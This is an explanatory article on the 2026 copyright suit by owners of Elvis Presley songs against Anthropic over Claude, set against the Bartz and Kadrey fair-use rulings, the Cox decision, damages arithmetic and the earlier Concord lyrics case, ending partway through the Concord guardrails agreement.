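# The Elvis Presley song owners' suit against Anthropic and the other music-publisher lawsuits over Claude

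## Song copyrights, AI training and the rulings that came before the music suits

On October 23, 2026, the owners of rights in 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded sued Anthropic, the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude. Their complaint, filed in federal court in Northern California, alleges that Anthropic copied the lyrics to train Claude without permission. Music publishers, which own or administer song copyrights for songwriters and their heirs, had already filed five suits with similar accusations. Concord, Universal and ABKCO filed the first, called Concord I here, in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. They filed another, Concord II, in January 2026 over 20,517 works. BMG sued in March 2026. Round Hill sued in August, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed a joint suit the same month.

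The public record of these cases consists mostly of allegations and argument. Both sides repeatedly cite two rulings about books. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court ruled, two days apart, on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted text without paying for it. The judges reached the same result on training but disagreed about much of the reasoning.

### Two copyrights in one song

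A record carries two copyrights, one for the composition, meaning the song's music and words, and one for the sound recording, meaning a particular recorded performance. Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller wrote "Hound Dog," which Big Mama Thornton recorded in 1952 and Presley in 1956, so the two recordings share one composition. The owners usually differ too, since publishers tend to hold compositions and record labels tend to hold recordings. Presley made his name singing songs that other people wrote, so a suit over those songs concerns the writers' work.

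The Copyright Act protects musical works "including any accompanying words", so lyrics belong to the composition, and anyone who types out a lyric copies part of it. The recording right is narrower and covers only the recorded sounds. A chatbot that returns only text can therefore reproduce all the lyrics Presley sang, but not his recordings of them.

### How a lyric reaches a model

If the lyric is on a website, a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, can copy it. The nonprofit Common Crawl collects web pages this way on a huge scale and gives the results away. It supplied about two-thirds of the training data for the first two versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The same lyric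 may also appear in a printed songbook. A company can buy and scan the book, or download a copy from a shadow library, an online collection of pirated books such as LibGen or PiLiMi.

Software then extracts the main text, leaving out menus and advertisements on web pages and headers, footers and page numbers in books. If a footer contained the songwriter's name or the copyright notice, this step can remove that too.

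Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the remaining steps for Anthropic's books. Engineers copied each selected book from a central store into a working set and cleaned that copy. They then converted the cleaned text into tokens, short runs of characters that Anthropic's own dictionary maps to numbers, and copied the tokenized version repeatedly during training. All of these are training copies, and Anthropic conceded that it made so many that even an estimate would be impractical.

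As Chhabria described training, the software removes a word from a piece of text, predicts the missing word, and adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right, repeating this billions or trillions of times. The resulting model is a very large set of numbers that record how words tend to follow one another, and it has no file containing the lyric.

A model may still be able to reproduce a lyric. When a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can learn to continue it word for word, which engineers call memorization. Popular lyrics are plausible candidates because many websites carry the same words and a chorus repeats within the song. How much a given model memorizes has to be shown with evidence, and that evidence differed in the two book cases. In Anthropic's case, the plaintiffs argued that the finished models held "compressed" copies of their books,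 and Alsup assumed this was true without making a finding. In Meta's case, experts on both sides ran tests designed to make Llama repeat its training text, and neither side reported more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Fifty words is a few sentences of a novel but can be the whole chorus of a song, so the result that helped Meta may not help a defendant as much in a case about lyrics.

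Guardrails are filters and further training intended to stop a model from reproducing protected text. If a lyric still appears in an answer, the publisher can bring an output claim, which alleges that the text of the answer infringes its copyright. This is separate from any claim about copies used in training.

### Direct and secondary infringement

Copyright owners have exclusive rights that include reproducing a work, adapting it and distributing copies. Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a legal excuse infringes directly, regardless of intent. Claims over training copies are for direct infringement because the AI company makes the copies itself. Torrenting, which is downloading through the BitTorrent network, can involve two rights because users typically upload pieces of a file to strangers while they download the rest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court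 that covers California, has held that downloading infringes the reproduction right and uploading infringes the distribution right.

When Claude supplies a lyric at a user's request, it is harder to say who made the copy. A publisher can argue that Anthropic did. It can also argue that the user did and that Anthropic is liable for the user's infringement. Only the second argument requires secondary liability, which courts have recognized in two forms. Contributory liability applies to someone who culpably helps another person infringe. Vicarious liability applies to someone who profits from an infringement and has the right and ability to stop it.

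On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove. Record companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers they had accused of music piracy. The Court ruled unanimously for Cox, holding that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A plaintiff can show that intent by proving that the provider either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to act is not enough.

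Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) points out that the copyright statute has no framework for contributory infringement and that the Court has long borrowed one from patent law. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other routes to liability open, including the older test of whether a defendant materially contributed to the infringement. The ruling left vicarious liability unchanged. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes that the appeals court had already thrown out that part of the verdict and that the Supreme Court reviewed only the contributory claim.

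The law firm Knobbe Martens expects that Cox could affect generative AI services. Claude drafts emails and writes code, so a publisher would struggle to show that Anthropic tailored it to copying songs. But Cox does not help Anthropic against a claim that it made the copies itself, which is the kind of claim that training raises.

### Fair use

The main defense to a claim of direct infringement is fair use, which excuses some copying that the owner never allowed. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

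1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount and importance of the portion used, measured against the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair-use factors together rather than counting how many favor each side. Much of the modern law comes from a music case, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court considered a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Under the first factor, courts mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose rather than merely replacing the original. The second factor gives creative works, such as novels and lyrics, more protection than computer code. The third factor depends on the first, because a defendant may copy a whole work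 if the purpose reasonably calls for it.

The fourth fair use factor, market effect, concerns whether the copy substitutes for the original. A harsh review may destroy demand for a book and still be fair, because nobody reads the review in place of the book. The Supreme Court has called market effect the most important factor. The defendant must prove the fair use defense as a whole, and a jury resolves any real dispute about the underlying facts. A defendant who loses often has to buy a license rather than stop copying.

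### What the statutes let a plaintiff recover

A copyright owner who proves infringement may choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets the range at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, no matter how many copies were made. The maximum rises to $150,000 for willful infringement, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know the use was infringing. In Cox, a 2019 jury awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, almost $100,000 each, as Stohr reported in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026). The appeals court later threw out that award.

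Two further claims come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a work, such as encryption. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that a plaintiff does not have to connect the circumvention to any infringement, and it left open whether fair use could be a defense. Statutory damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

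Section 1202 protects copyright management information (CMI), the titles, credits and notices attached to a work. Removing it is unlawful only if the defendant does so intentionally and knows, or has reason to know, that the removal will enable or conceal infringement. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Two days after his main ruling for Meta, Chhabria dismissed the plaintiffs' CMI claim because the copying was fair use, which left no infringement to enable or conceal (Sookman 2025). On that reasoning, a publisher who loses on fair use also loses the CMI claim over the same copying.

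### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 over its copying of books. In early 2021 its cofounder Ben Mann had downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books, and that June he downloaded at least five million pirated copies from LibGen. Anthropic added at least two million more from PiLiMi in July 2022. Buying or licensing books would have meant what chief executive Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". From 2024 the company instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It put all the downloaded and scanned books in a central library that it planned to keep forever.

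Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the material facts are not in dispute. It argued that it had only one use for the books, training models, and that this justified every copy it made along the way. The authors argued there were at least two uses, building a library and training models on parts of it. Alsup agreed with the authors, and most of his June 23, 2025 ruling follows from that distinction.

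Alsup held that the training copies were fair use and called their purpose transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors had argued that training a model on books is like training a person to write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup answered that nobody may charge a reader each time she recalls a book or draws on it in her own writing. He found more merit in their argument that the copying was unnecessary, since Anthropic could have trained on other books or on none. But the law requires only that the copying be reasonably necessary, and models need billions of words.

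The plaintiffs predicted that an explosion of competing works would harm the market for their books. Alsup assumed their facts were right but held that such harm does not count, any more than harm from teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also refused to count lost fees for training licenses because, in his view, copyright gives authors no claim to that market.

Much of this reasoning depends on the fact that the authors never alleged that Claude gave users infringing text. Alsup repeatedly noted this and wrote that if the outputs had been infringing, the authors "would have a different case". A music publisher that alleges infringing outputs is trying to bring such a case.

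Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library. Anthropic's best precedents were decisions on reverse engineering, such as *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit excused a company that had copied entire video games to learn how to make compatible ones. Alsup answered that the company in *Sega* had bought its games and copied them solely for that purpose, whereas Anthropic had paid nothing and kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them. He therefore found that all four fair use factors weighed against Anthropic. He held that scanning the print books was fair use on the narrow ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

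Alsup also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it, but he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis. His holding covers pirated copies kept in a permanent library and leaves open the legal status of pirated copies used only for training.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Chhabria ruled on June 25 in a suit that thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had brought against Meta over Llama. Meta had first tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million, but publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights, and some never replied. After the question went to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta used LibGen instead, and it later torrented a larger collection called Anna's Archive.

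Meta won, but Chhabria spent most of the opinion's opening pages explaining why companies like Meta should usually lose. He asked whether it is illegal to feed protected works to a model without permission, and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". His reason was market dilution, the theory that AI-written works can harm the market for human ones by flooding it, even if they copy none of them.

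He sorted the possible market harms into three. The first was that a model might reproduce the plaintiffs' books, which Llama could not do to any meaningful extent. The second was that authors might lose licensing fees for AI training. He thought counting those fees would be circular, since every fair-use defendant has by definition not paid for the disputed use. Alsup had rejected the same licensing argument two days earlier. The third was dilution, the theory he thought could win.

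Meta and a group of law professors objected that only infringing outputs should matter, because copyright has never shielded authors from lawful competition. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other. Earlier courts could ignore this indirect effect, he reasoned, because they were comparing one book with another, whereas a language model can produce millions. He also called the schoolchildren analogy "inapt".

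He also described the theory's weaknesses. Machine-written mysteries probably would not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, though they might keep readers from finding the next Agatha Christie. Dilution most threatens unknown and interchangeable work, so the theory is harder to apply to Presley's hits. The right comparison is with a world where models exist but were trained on no copyrighted books, so a plaintiff has to show how much difference those books made.

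The thirteen authors had presented almost no evidence of market dilution. They did not raise it in their complaint or their own motion. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales, and they had no data to rebut this. Chhabria therefore decided the fourth factor, and with it the case on training, in Meta's favor, but he warned that his ruling bound only these plaintiffs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, an entry in its index of decisions, gives the outcome as "Fair use found", which is correct but misleading without that limit.

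Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about piracy, this time in the AI company's favor. He agreed that downloading from a shadow library is a separate use, but said a court must judge it by its final purpose. Since Meta's purpose was training, he found that the downloads were fair use too. He did not rule on whether Meta had unlawfully uploaded books to others while torrenting, and that claim stayed in the case.

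| Factor | Bartz: training copies | Bartz: purchased and scanned books | Bartz: pirated library | Kadrey: downloading and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount used | For | For | Against | For |
| Market effect | For | Neutral | Against | For, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

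Neither ruling binds other judges, even in the same courthouse. Chhabria's discussion of dilution carries even less formal weight, because Meta won and he did not need it to reach that result. It has mattered mainly as a guide for later plaintiffs. The parties to Concord I now argue over both opinions.

### The Bartz settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial in December 2025 over the pirated library. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That looks high for the works that finally qualified. According to the Authors Guild, removing duplicates and ineligible works cut about seven million downloaded copies to roughly 500,000 titles. Even at $150,000 each, the 482,460 works on the final list would come to about $72 billion, though that was still more than enough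 to make a settlement attractive.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, over objections that the sum was too small. She awarded the authors' lawyers a little over $101 million of the $187.5 million they asked for. Two firms she left out of the award are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

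The payment is about $3,000 per book, which authors and publishers share. The Authors Guild reports that this is four times the statutory minimum of $750, which the court observed is also the most common award in copyright cases. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the week of November 23, 2026 as the expected date of the first payments, which would cover about 70% of each award. The rest would follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

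Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said on the day the court approved the settlement that Alsup's fair-use ruling on training "remains the law today". The ruling is one trial judge's decision, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Anthropic had already won on training and faced trial only over the pirated library, so the settlement money is tied to piracy. The authors released claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their books up to August 25, 2025, but kept any claims over Claude's outputs and later conduct. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately, and the music publishers behind Concord II have used the findings about pirated books in their own suit.

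## The Elvis Presley song owners' complaint of October 2026

The owners of the Presley songs sued three months after the court approved the Bartz settlement, and they draw on the rulings and filings from that case. Their suit, *ABG EPE IP LLC et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, No. 5:26-cv-12473, is in the court's San Jose division. The 28-page complaint alleges direct copyright infringement, bypassing access controls, and removing copyright management information, according to *Elvis song owners' complaint against Anthropic is now public* (2026) from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

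Richard Busch, the owners' lead lawyer, also filed Round Hill's suit against Anthropic (PayAuthors, *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs*, 2026). He is best known for representing Marvin Gaye's family in their case against Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, in which a jury found that "Blurred Lines" infringed Gaye's "Got to Give It Up".

### The plaintiffs and the "Elvis estate"

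The suit has seven plaintiffs. The first is ABG EPE IP LLC, a unit of Authentic Brands Group, which buys and licenses celebrity names and consumer brands. The others are two music publishers, Abilene Music and Raleigh Music Publishing; family trusts connected to the songwriter Luigi Creatore and to the Aberbachs; and one individual, Jason Simeon Aberbach.

Some coverage calls this group the Elvis Presley estate. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic sued for allegedly stealing from The King* does so in its subheading, but later describes Authentic Brands, more accurately, as a company that bought a dead artist's intellectual property. An estate holds a dead person's property until it passes to the heirs. Presley died in 1977, and his daughter, Lisa Marie Presley, eventually inherited. In 2005 she sold 85% of the business that managed his name, image and music interests to the entertainment company CKX,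 whose successor sold those rights to Authentic Brands in 2013. The family kept the Graceland house.

Authentic Brands now controls Presley's name, image and trademarks and a large share of his song catalog, according to Direct Input Music Magazine's *Elvis Presley’s Music Owners Sue Anthropic in $41 Million AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The suit concerns only the songs. The owners do not accuse Claude of imitating Presley's voice or claim rights over his recordings, most of which belong to Sony Music through its RCA label. The other six plaintiffs own or administer rights in songs, and none is a member of Presley's family.

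### How the songs reached these owners

Presley's publishing business began with Jean and Julian Aberbach, two brothers from Vienna who ran the American music publisher Hill and Range. They had already set up publishing companies jointly with country singers, and they made a similar arrangement with Presley when RCA bought his contract from Sun Records in 1955. They set up Elvis Presley Music and later Gladys Music, named after his mother, and Presley owned half of each.

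The arrangement made money because a Presley recording could sell millions of copies, and the song's publisher earned a royalty on each one. Hill and Range brought songs to his recording sessions. A writer who wanted Presley to record a song usually had to assign the publishing rights to one of the joint companies, and often had to give up about a third of their own royalties. Otis Blackwell, generally regarded as the writer of "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up", shared the credit on both with Presley. Presley therefore gained an ownership interest in many songs that other people had written.

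The plaintiffs fit this history. Authentic Brands bought what had been Presley's side of the business, and the Aberbach plaintiffs share the name of his publishing partners. Luigi Creatore wrote "Can't Help Falling in Love" with Hugo Peretti and George David Weiss for the 1961 film *Blue Hawaii*.

A writer's family can also recover rights that the writer signed away. For songs published before 1978, the Copyright Act lets authors or their heirs end a transfer 56 years after the copyright began, if they give notice in time. "Can't Help Falling in Love" reached that age in 2017. The Creatore trust may hold its share for this reason or through an agreement. Either way, the plaintiffs will have to prove ownership of each song, because an infringement claim fails without it.

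The copyrights in some of the 274 songs could be harder to enforce than those in the hits. Direct Input Music Magazine mentions "Run On" and "Farther Along", which are gospel songs older than Presley's 1966 recordings of them. A copyright in an arrangement of a public-domain song covers only what the arranger added. Claude returns text, so a new harmony or piano part would be irrelevant. If the words of these two songs are in the public domain, the owners may have little to claim for them.

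### Training copies and the "central library"

In their infringement claim, the owners allege that Anthropic scraped the lyrics from websites, kept them in a permanent central library, and copied them again to train Claude. They also allege that it torrented books from LibGen that contained the lyrics.

*Elvis Presley's songs put Claude's training under legal scrutiny* (Popular AI, 2026) names Common Crawl and The Pile as two of the alleged sources of web text. The Pile is a large collection of text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It includes subtitles from YouTube videos, and captions on a music video can contain the song's full lyrics. The owners point to a YouTube subtitle dataset that reportedly contains some of their songs.

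This is the most specific evidence reported so far, but a song may be in a dataset that Anthropic never used, or in a part that its engineers filtered out before training. The list of 274 songs attached to the suit identifies the copyrights the owners are asserting but does not show that Anthropic copied each song.

The owners fill part of this gap with allegations "on information and belief", a phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show. Courts often accept such allegations when the defendant has the records, as Anthropic does here, as long as the complaint gives enough facts to make them plausible. Popular AI lists the kinds of records that could connect a lyric to a model: training logs, saved versions of datasets, and records of how Anthropic acquired and processed its text. The owners can demand such records if the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand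 over evidence.

Popular lyrics appear on so many websites that a company that trained on a large share of the public web very likely collected the lyrics to "All Shook Up". The inference is weaker for the lesser-known songs on the list, such as "If You Think I Don't Need You".

The phrase "central library" comes from Bartz, where the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. If the Presley owners can show that Anthropic kept their lyrics in a similar library, they have a claim even if a judge accepts the ruling on training.

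But lyrics scraped from websites differ considerably from the pirated books in Bartz. A website may have a license to show a lyric and let anyone read it for free, so it isn't clear that a company that copies the page has avoided paying for anything. Judge Alsup also allowed Anthropic to keep scans of books it had bought, so a permanent library can be lawful. The song owners can answer that they sold Anthropic nothing, whereas it had paid for those books.

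The LibGen allegation is much closer to Bartz. To prove it, the owners would need to find particular books, such as Presley songbooks, among the files Anthropic downloaded. The lawyers in Bartz already had to match those files to titles, so finding the books should be easier than tracing a lyric through billions of web pages. Even if the owners found them, Anthropic could argue that a court should judge the download by its final purpose, as Judge Chhabria did in Meta's case.

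Statutory damages are awarded per song, so the owners would need to prove only one unexcused copy of a lyric to win an award for that song. Proving that Anthropic copied the lyric at four different stages would not produce four awards, though it could persuade a jury to choose a higher figure.

### Claude's answers

The infringement claim also covers what Claude writes for users. *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission* (Kreps, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that Claude has reproduced "virtually every song from every catalog available on the internet". The owners also allege that Claude still infringes despite the guardrails Anthropic introduced after earlier suits.

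The evidence covers much less than the accusation does. The complaint reportedly includes no Claude output that copies a Presley song. Its main example is a recent exchange with one of the latest versions of Claude. The owners say that Claude recreated specific songs "for a modern audience" when asked, and wrote that its "renders" stayed very close to the originals. Popular AI also notes that the owners have not published outputs for each of the 274 titles.

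This omission is strange because evidence of this kind is the easiest for a plaintiff to get. Anyone with an account can ask Claude for the words to "Return to Sender" without needing Anthropic's training records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The owners may be saving their examples for later, or the guardrails may have blocked most of their attempts. Blocked attempts would help Anthropic on the output claim but would not settle whether it copied the lyrics for training.

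For any example, the owners would have to provide the full context, including the exact prompt and answer and the version of Claude. A lyric that a user had pasted into the conversation, or that Claude had found through a web search, would not show that the model had memorized it.

Much of the output claim concerns rewritten songs, which the owners call "unlicensed derivative works". Copyright covers adaptations as well as exact copies, so a new version can infringe even if most of the words have changed, provided it keeps enough of the original's protected expression. Copyright does not protect a song's theme, its title or a stock phrase about lost love. The comparison here would be between two texts, so Busch could not rely on the similarities of rhythm and instrumentation that featured in the "Blurred Lines" trial.

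The owners bring no separate claim for contributory or vicarious infringement. The suit therefore avoids the Supreme Court's Cox decision, but the owners must show that Anthropic itself, rather than the user, made each infringing answer. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant is a direct infringer only if its own conduct caused the copying, and the court held in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) that merely operating a system that others use to copy is not enough.

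Anthropic could say that the user chose the song and asked for the rewrite. The owners could reasonably reply that when a user types only a title, every line of the lyric comes from Anthropic's system.

### Logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs

The owners also allege, under Section 1201, that Anthropic got past logins, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and similar barriers on licensed lyrics and streaming sites. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs, meant to stop automated programs.

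The claim is worth little money but could matter if Anthropic wins on fair use. In the Ninth Circuit, the claim doesn't require a link to infringement, and fair use may not be a defense to it. The owners could therefore lose the dispute over training and still argue that Anthropic broke the law in getting the text.

To win, the song owners would have to show that a particular barrier restricted public access to the lyric and that Anthropic's software bypassed it. A login for paying subscribers only plainly controls access. But a CAPTCHA that appears only after a visitor has opened hundreds of pages leaves the first pages open to everyone, and Anthropic could argue that such a CAPTCHA limits the speed of copying more than access to the work.

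This claim is also in some tension with the allegations about datasets. If Anthropic got a lyric from Common Crawl or The Pile, it received a copy that someone else had already collected, so it had no login or CAPTCHA to get past. The owners can allege both routes at this stage because they do not yet know which one Anthropic used for which song. Eventually they will need evidence that Anthropic's own software visited the protected sites.

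### Credits and the choice of extraction tool

A typical lyrics page has the song's title at the top, then the words, and often a line at the bottom naming the songwriters and publishers. The title and credits are copyright management information. The owners allege that Anthropic deliberately removed this information when it extracted text from web pages for training, and they base the allegation partly on Anthropic's choice of software.

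They say that Anthropic chose a tool called Newspaper over two alternatives, Readability and jusText. All three are free programs for separating the main text of a web page from the menus, advertisements and notices around it, but they work differently:

- **Readability** scores the parts of a page by features such as the amount of text and punctuation, then keeps the part most likely to be the article. Web browsers use versions of it for their "reader" modes.
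- **jusText** divides a page into blocks and judges each one by its length, the share of its text that consists of links, and how many common words like "the" and "of" it contains. It also looks at neighboring blocks, so a short line in the middle of good text can survive.
- **Newspaper** was designed for news articles. It stores the title, the authors and the body as separate items, so a company that saves only the body loses the title and any authors it has identified.

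The owners allege that Anthropic preferred Newspaper because it was better at removing notices and credits. Their claim depends on that motive, because Section 1202 requires both intent and a link to infringement. If software dropped a footer by accident, that would not count.

Anthropic has an innocent explanation. A model trained on raw web pages would learn to reproduce cookie warnings and copyright footers in the middle of its answers, so every developer tries to remove them. The comparison between the tools is also less clear than the owners suggest, because jusText's published code discards any block that contains the © symbol. The owners' best response would be internal messages in which engineers compared the tools and counted the loss of copyright notices as an advantage. Such messages could show that the removal was intentional, but not necessarily that anyone connected it with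 infringement.

In Concord I, the plaintiffs also alleged that Anthropic had picked algorithms that removed credits, and the court let their similar claim go forward, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *concord music group inc v anthropic pbc* (2025). That ruling gives the owners some support, but it means only that the theory is plausible enough to pursue, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim must assume that the alleged facts are true.

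### Why reports give different totals

Euronews' *Why are Elvis Presley rightsholders suing AI company Anthropic?* (2026) put the possible damages at more than $40 million, while Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* put them at nearly $50 million. Both figures are reasonable. The lower one covers only the infringement claim, at the maximum of $150,000 per song. The higher one is consistent with adding the maximum for the other two claims, assuming one violation per song.

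| Claim | Range set by statute | Minimum for 274 songs | Maximum for 274 songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | $750 to $150,000 per work | $205,500 | $41,100,000 |
| Bypassing access controls | $200 to $2,500 per act | $54,800 | $685,000 |
| Removing credits | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | $685,000 | $6,850,000 |
| All three | | $945,300 | $48,635,000 |

Using 274 in every row is a simplification, because infringement awards depend on the number of works, while the other two kinds of award depend on the number of violations. If one bypassed login gave access to fifty Presley lyrics, Anthropic could argue that it owed a single award for all fifty. The owners could argue for several awards on one song if Anthropic's software removed the same credit from many copies of its lyric.

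To get the maximum for infringement, the song owners must also prove that Anthropic acted willfully, meaning that it knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. Otherwise the limit is $30,000 per song, or $8.22 million for the whole list. Anthropic can argue that it had good reason to think training on lyrics was lawful, because Alsup held in 2025 that training on books was fair use. That argument is weak for copies it made before the ruling, and weaker still for anything it took from a pirate site.

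The Bartz settlement paid about $3,000 per book. At that rate, 274 songs would bring $822,000, about one-fiftieth of the $41.1 million in most headlines.

### The injunction and the destruction of copies

Besides money, the owners ask for an injunction ordering Anthropic to stop infringing and an accounting of the training materials it used. They also ask the court to have unauthorized copies impounded or destroyed. According to Popular AI, that request could cover copies in datasets and in the models themselves, because the owners allege that each new version of Claude contains copies of their songs.

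The Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies after a final judgment. Anthropic could easily delete a folder of lyrics, but removing a song from a model is harder because no particular group of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, corresponds to "Don't Be Cruel". Engineers can train a model to stop repeating a lyric or block the lyric with a filter, but to be sure of removing the lyric's influence, they would have to train a new model without it.

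A court would first have to decide whether the weights contain a copy. The statute defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form that people can perceive or reproduce, "either directly or with the aid of a machine". The owners could argue that if Claude can recite a song when its guardrails are off, the model must hold the song in such a form, just as a compressed audio file can hold a song that nobody could read by eye. Anthropic could answer that the weights record patterns across an enormous amount of text, and that being able to produce a chorus does not make a model a copy of the song.

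This would probably need testing song by song. A model may have memorized "Can't Help Falling in Love", which appears on many websites, and retained almost nothing of an obscure film song. Alsup made no finding on this point in Bartz, so the owners cannot rely on his ruling for it.

Even a complete win would not entitle the owners to the destruction of Claude. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show, among other things, that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the order would not harm the public interest. With 274 songs at issue, it would be hard to justify destroying a model that millions of people use. An order to delete stored lyrics and block Claude from reproducing them is much more realistic. The demand for destruction still has some value in negotiations, since Anthropic has far more to lose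 from a small chance of losing Claude than from the damages.

### Anthropic's response and the docket

Anthropic told reporters, "We disagree with the claims and intend to defend this case fully." It had not filed an answer when PayAuthors described the complaint on October 28. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after formal delivery of the complaint, or 60 days if it waives formal delivery, so a response could come in late December or later.

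Anthropic will almost certainly argue fair use, since it has done so in earlier cases. It could also argue that some claims were filed too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and in the Ninth Circuit the period generally starts when they discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. The Presley owners sued three years and five days after Concord, Universal and ABKCO filed their widely reported suit over Claude and song lyrics on October 18, 2023.

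Anthropic could argue that any music publisher should have been on notice from that first date. The owners could reply that a suit over other companies' songs gave them no definite information about their own, and that Anthropic's use of LibGen became widely known only through Bartz. Each new act of copying also starts its own three-year period, so this defense would not protect Anthropic from claims over its recent models.

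The complaint may first face a motion to dismiss. If Anthropic files one, it can cite a new order in Concord II. On November 4, a judge dismissed the claims in that case with leave to amend, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

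## The 2023 lyrics suit by Universal, Concord and ABKCO

Concord I is the oldest of the music suits against Anthropic and the first to reach summary judgment. It is in the same San Jose division as the Presley owners' case, and Judge Eumi K. Lee heard the main arguments two days before those owners filed. Alsup wrote that Bartz would have been a different case if Claude had given users infringing text, and the publishers in Concord I say that Claude gave users infringing copies of their lyrics.

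### From Nashville to San Jose

Eight companies sued Anthropic on October 18, 2023, in federal court in Nashville. Six belong to Universal, and the others are Concord and ABKCO. Their complaint alleged that Claude returned a nearly identical copy of the words to Katy Perry's "Roar" when asked for them, and lines from Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly. The second example is worse for Anthropic because the request did not mention McLean's song or ask for existing lyrics.

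Anthropic, a San Francisco company, objected that a Tennessee court had no jurisdiction over it. The judge in Nashville agreed and transferred the case in June 2024 to the Northern District of California, where it became No. 5:24-cv-03811.

At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per song, damages for the 499 lyrics would total about $75 million, one-twentieth of the Bartz settlement. The publishers also wanted Anthropic to stop training on their lyrics, and they asked for that before trial.

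### The guardrails agreement and the refused injunction

The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that controls a defendant's conduct while a case is pending. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024), the order would require Anthropic to keep guardrails that prevented Claude from reproducing their lyrics and bar it from training future models on those lyrics. Lee heard four hours of argument in November 2024.

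The parties settled the first part themselves. Under a stipulation that Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and to apply similar ones to new models. If the publishers find that lyrics are still getting past the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing. If Anthropic replies that it won't fix the problem, the publishers can go back to the judge. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

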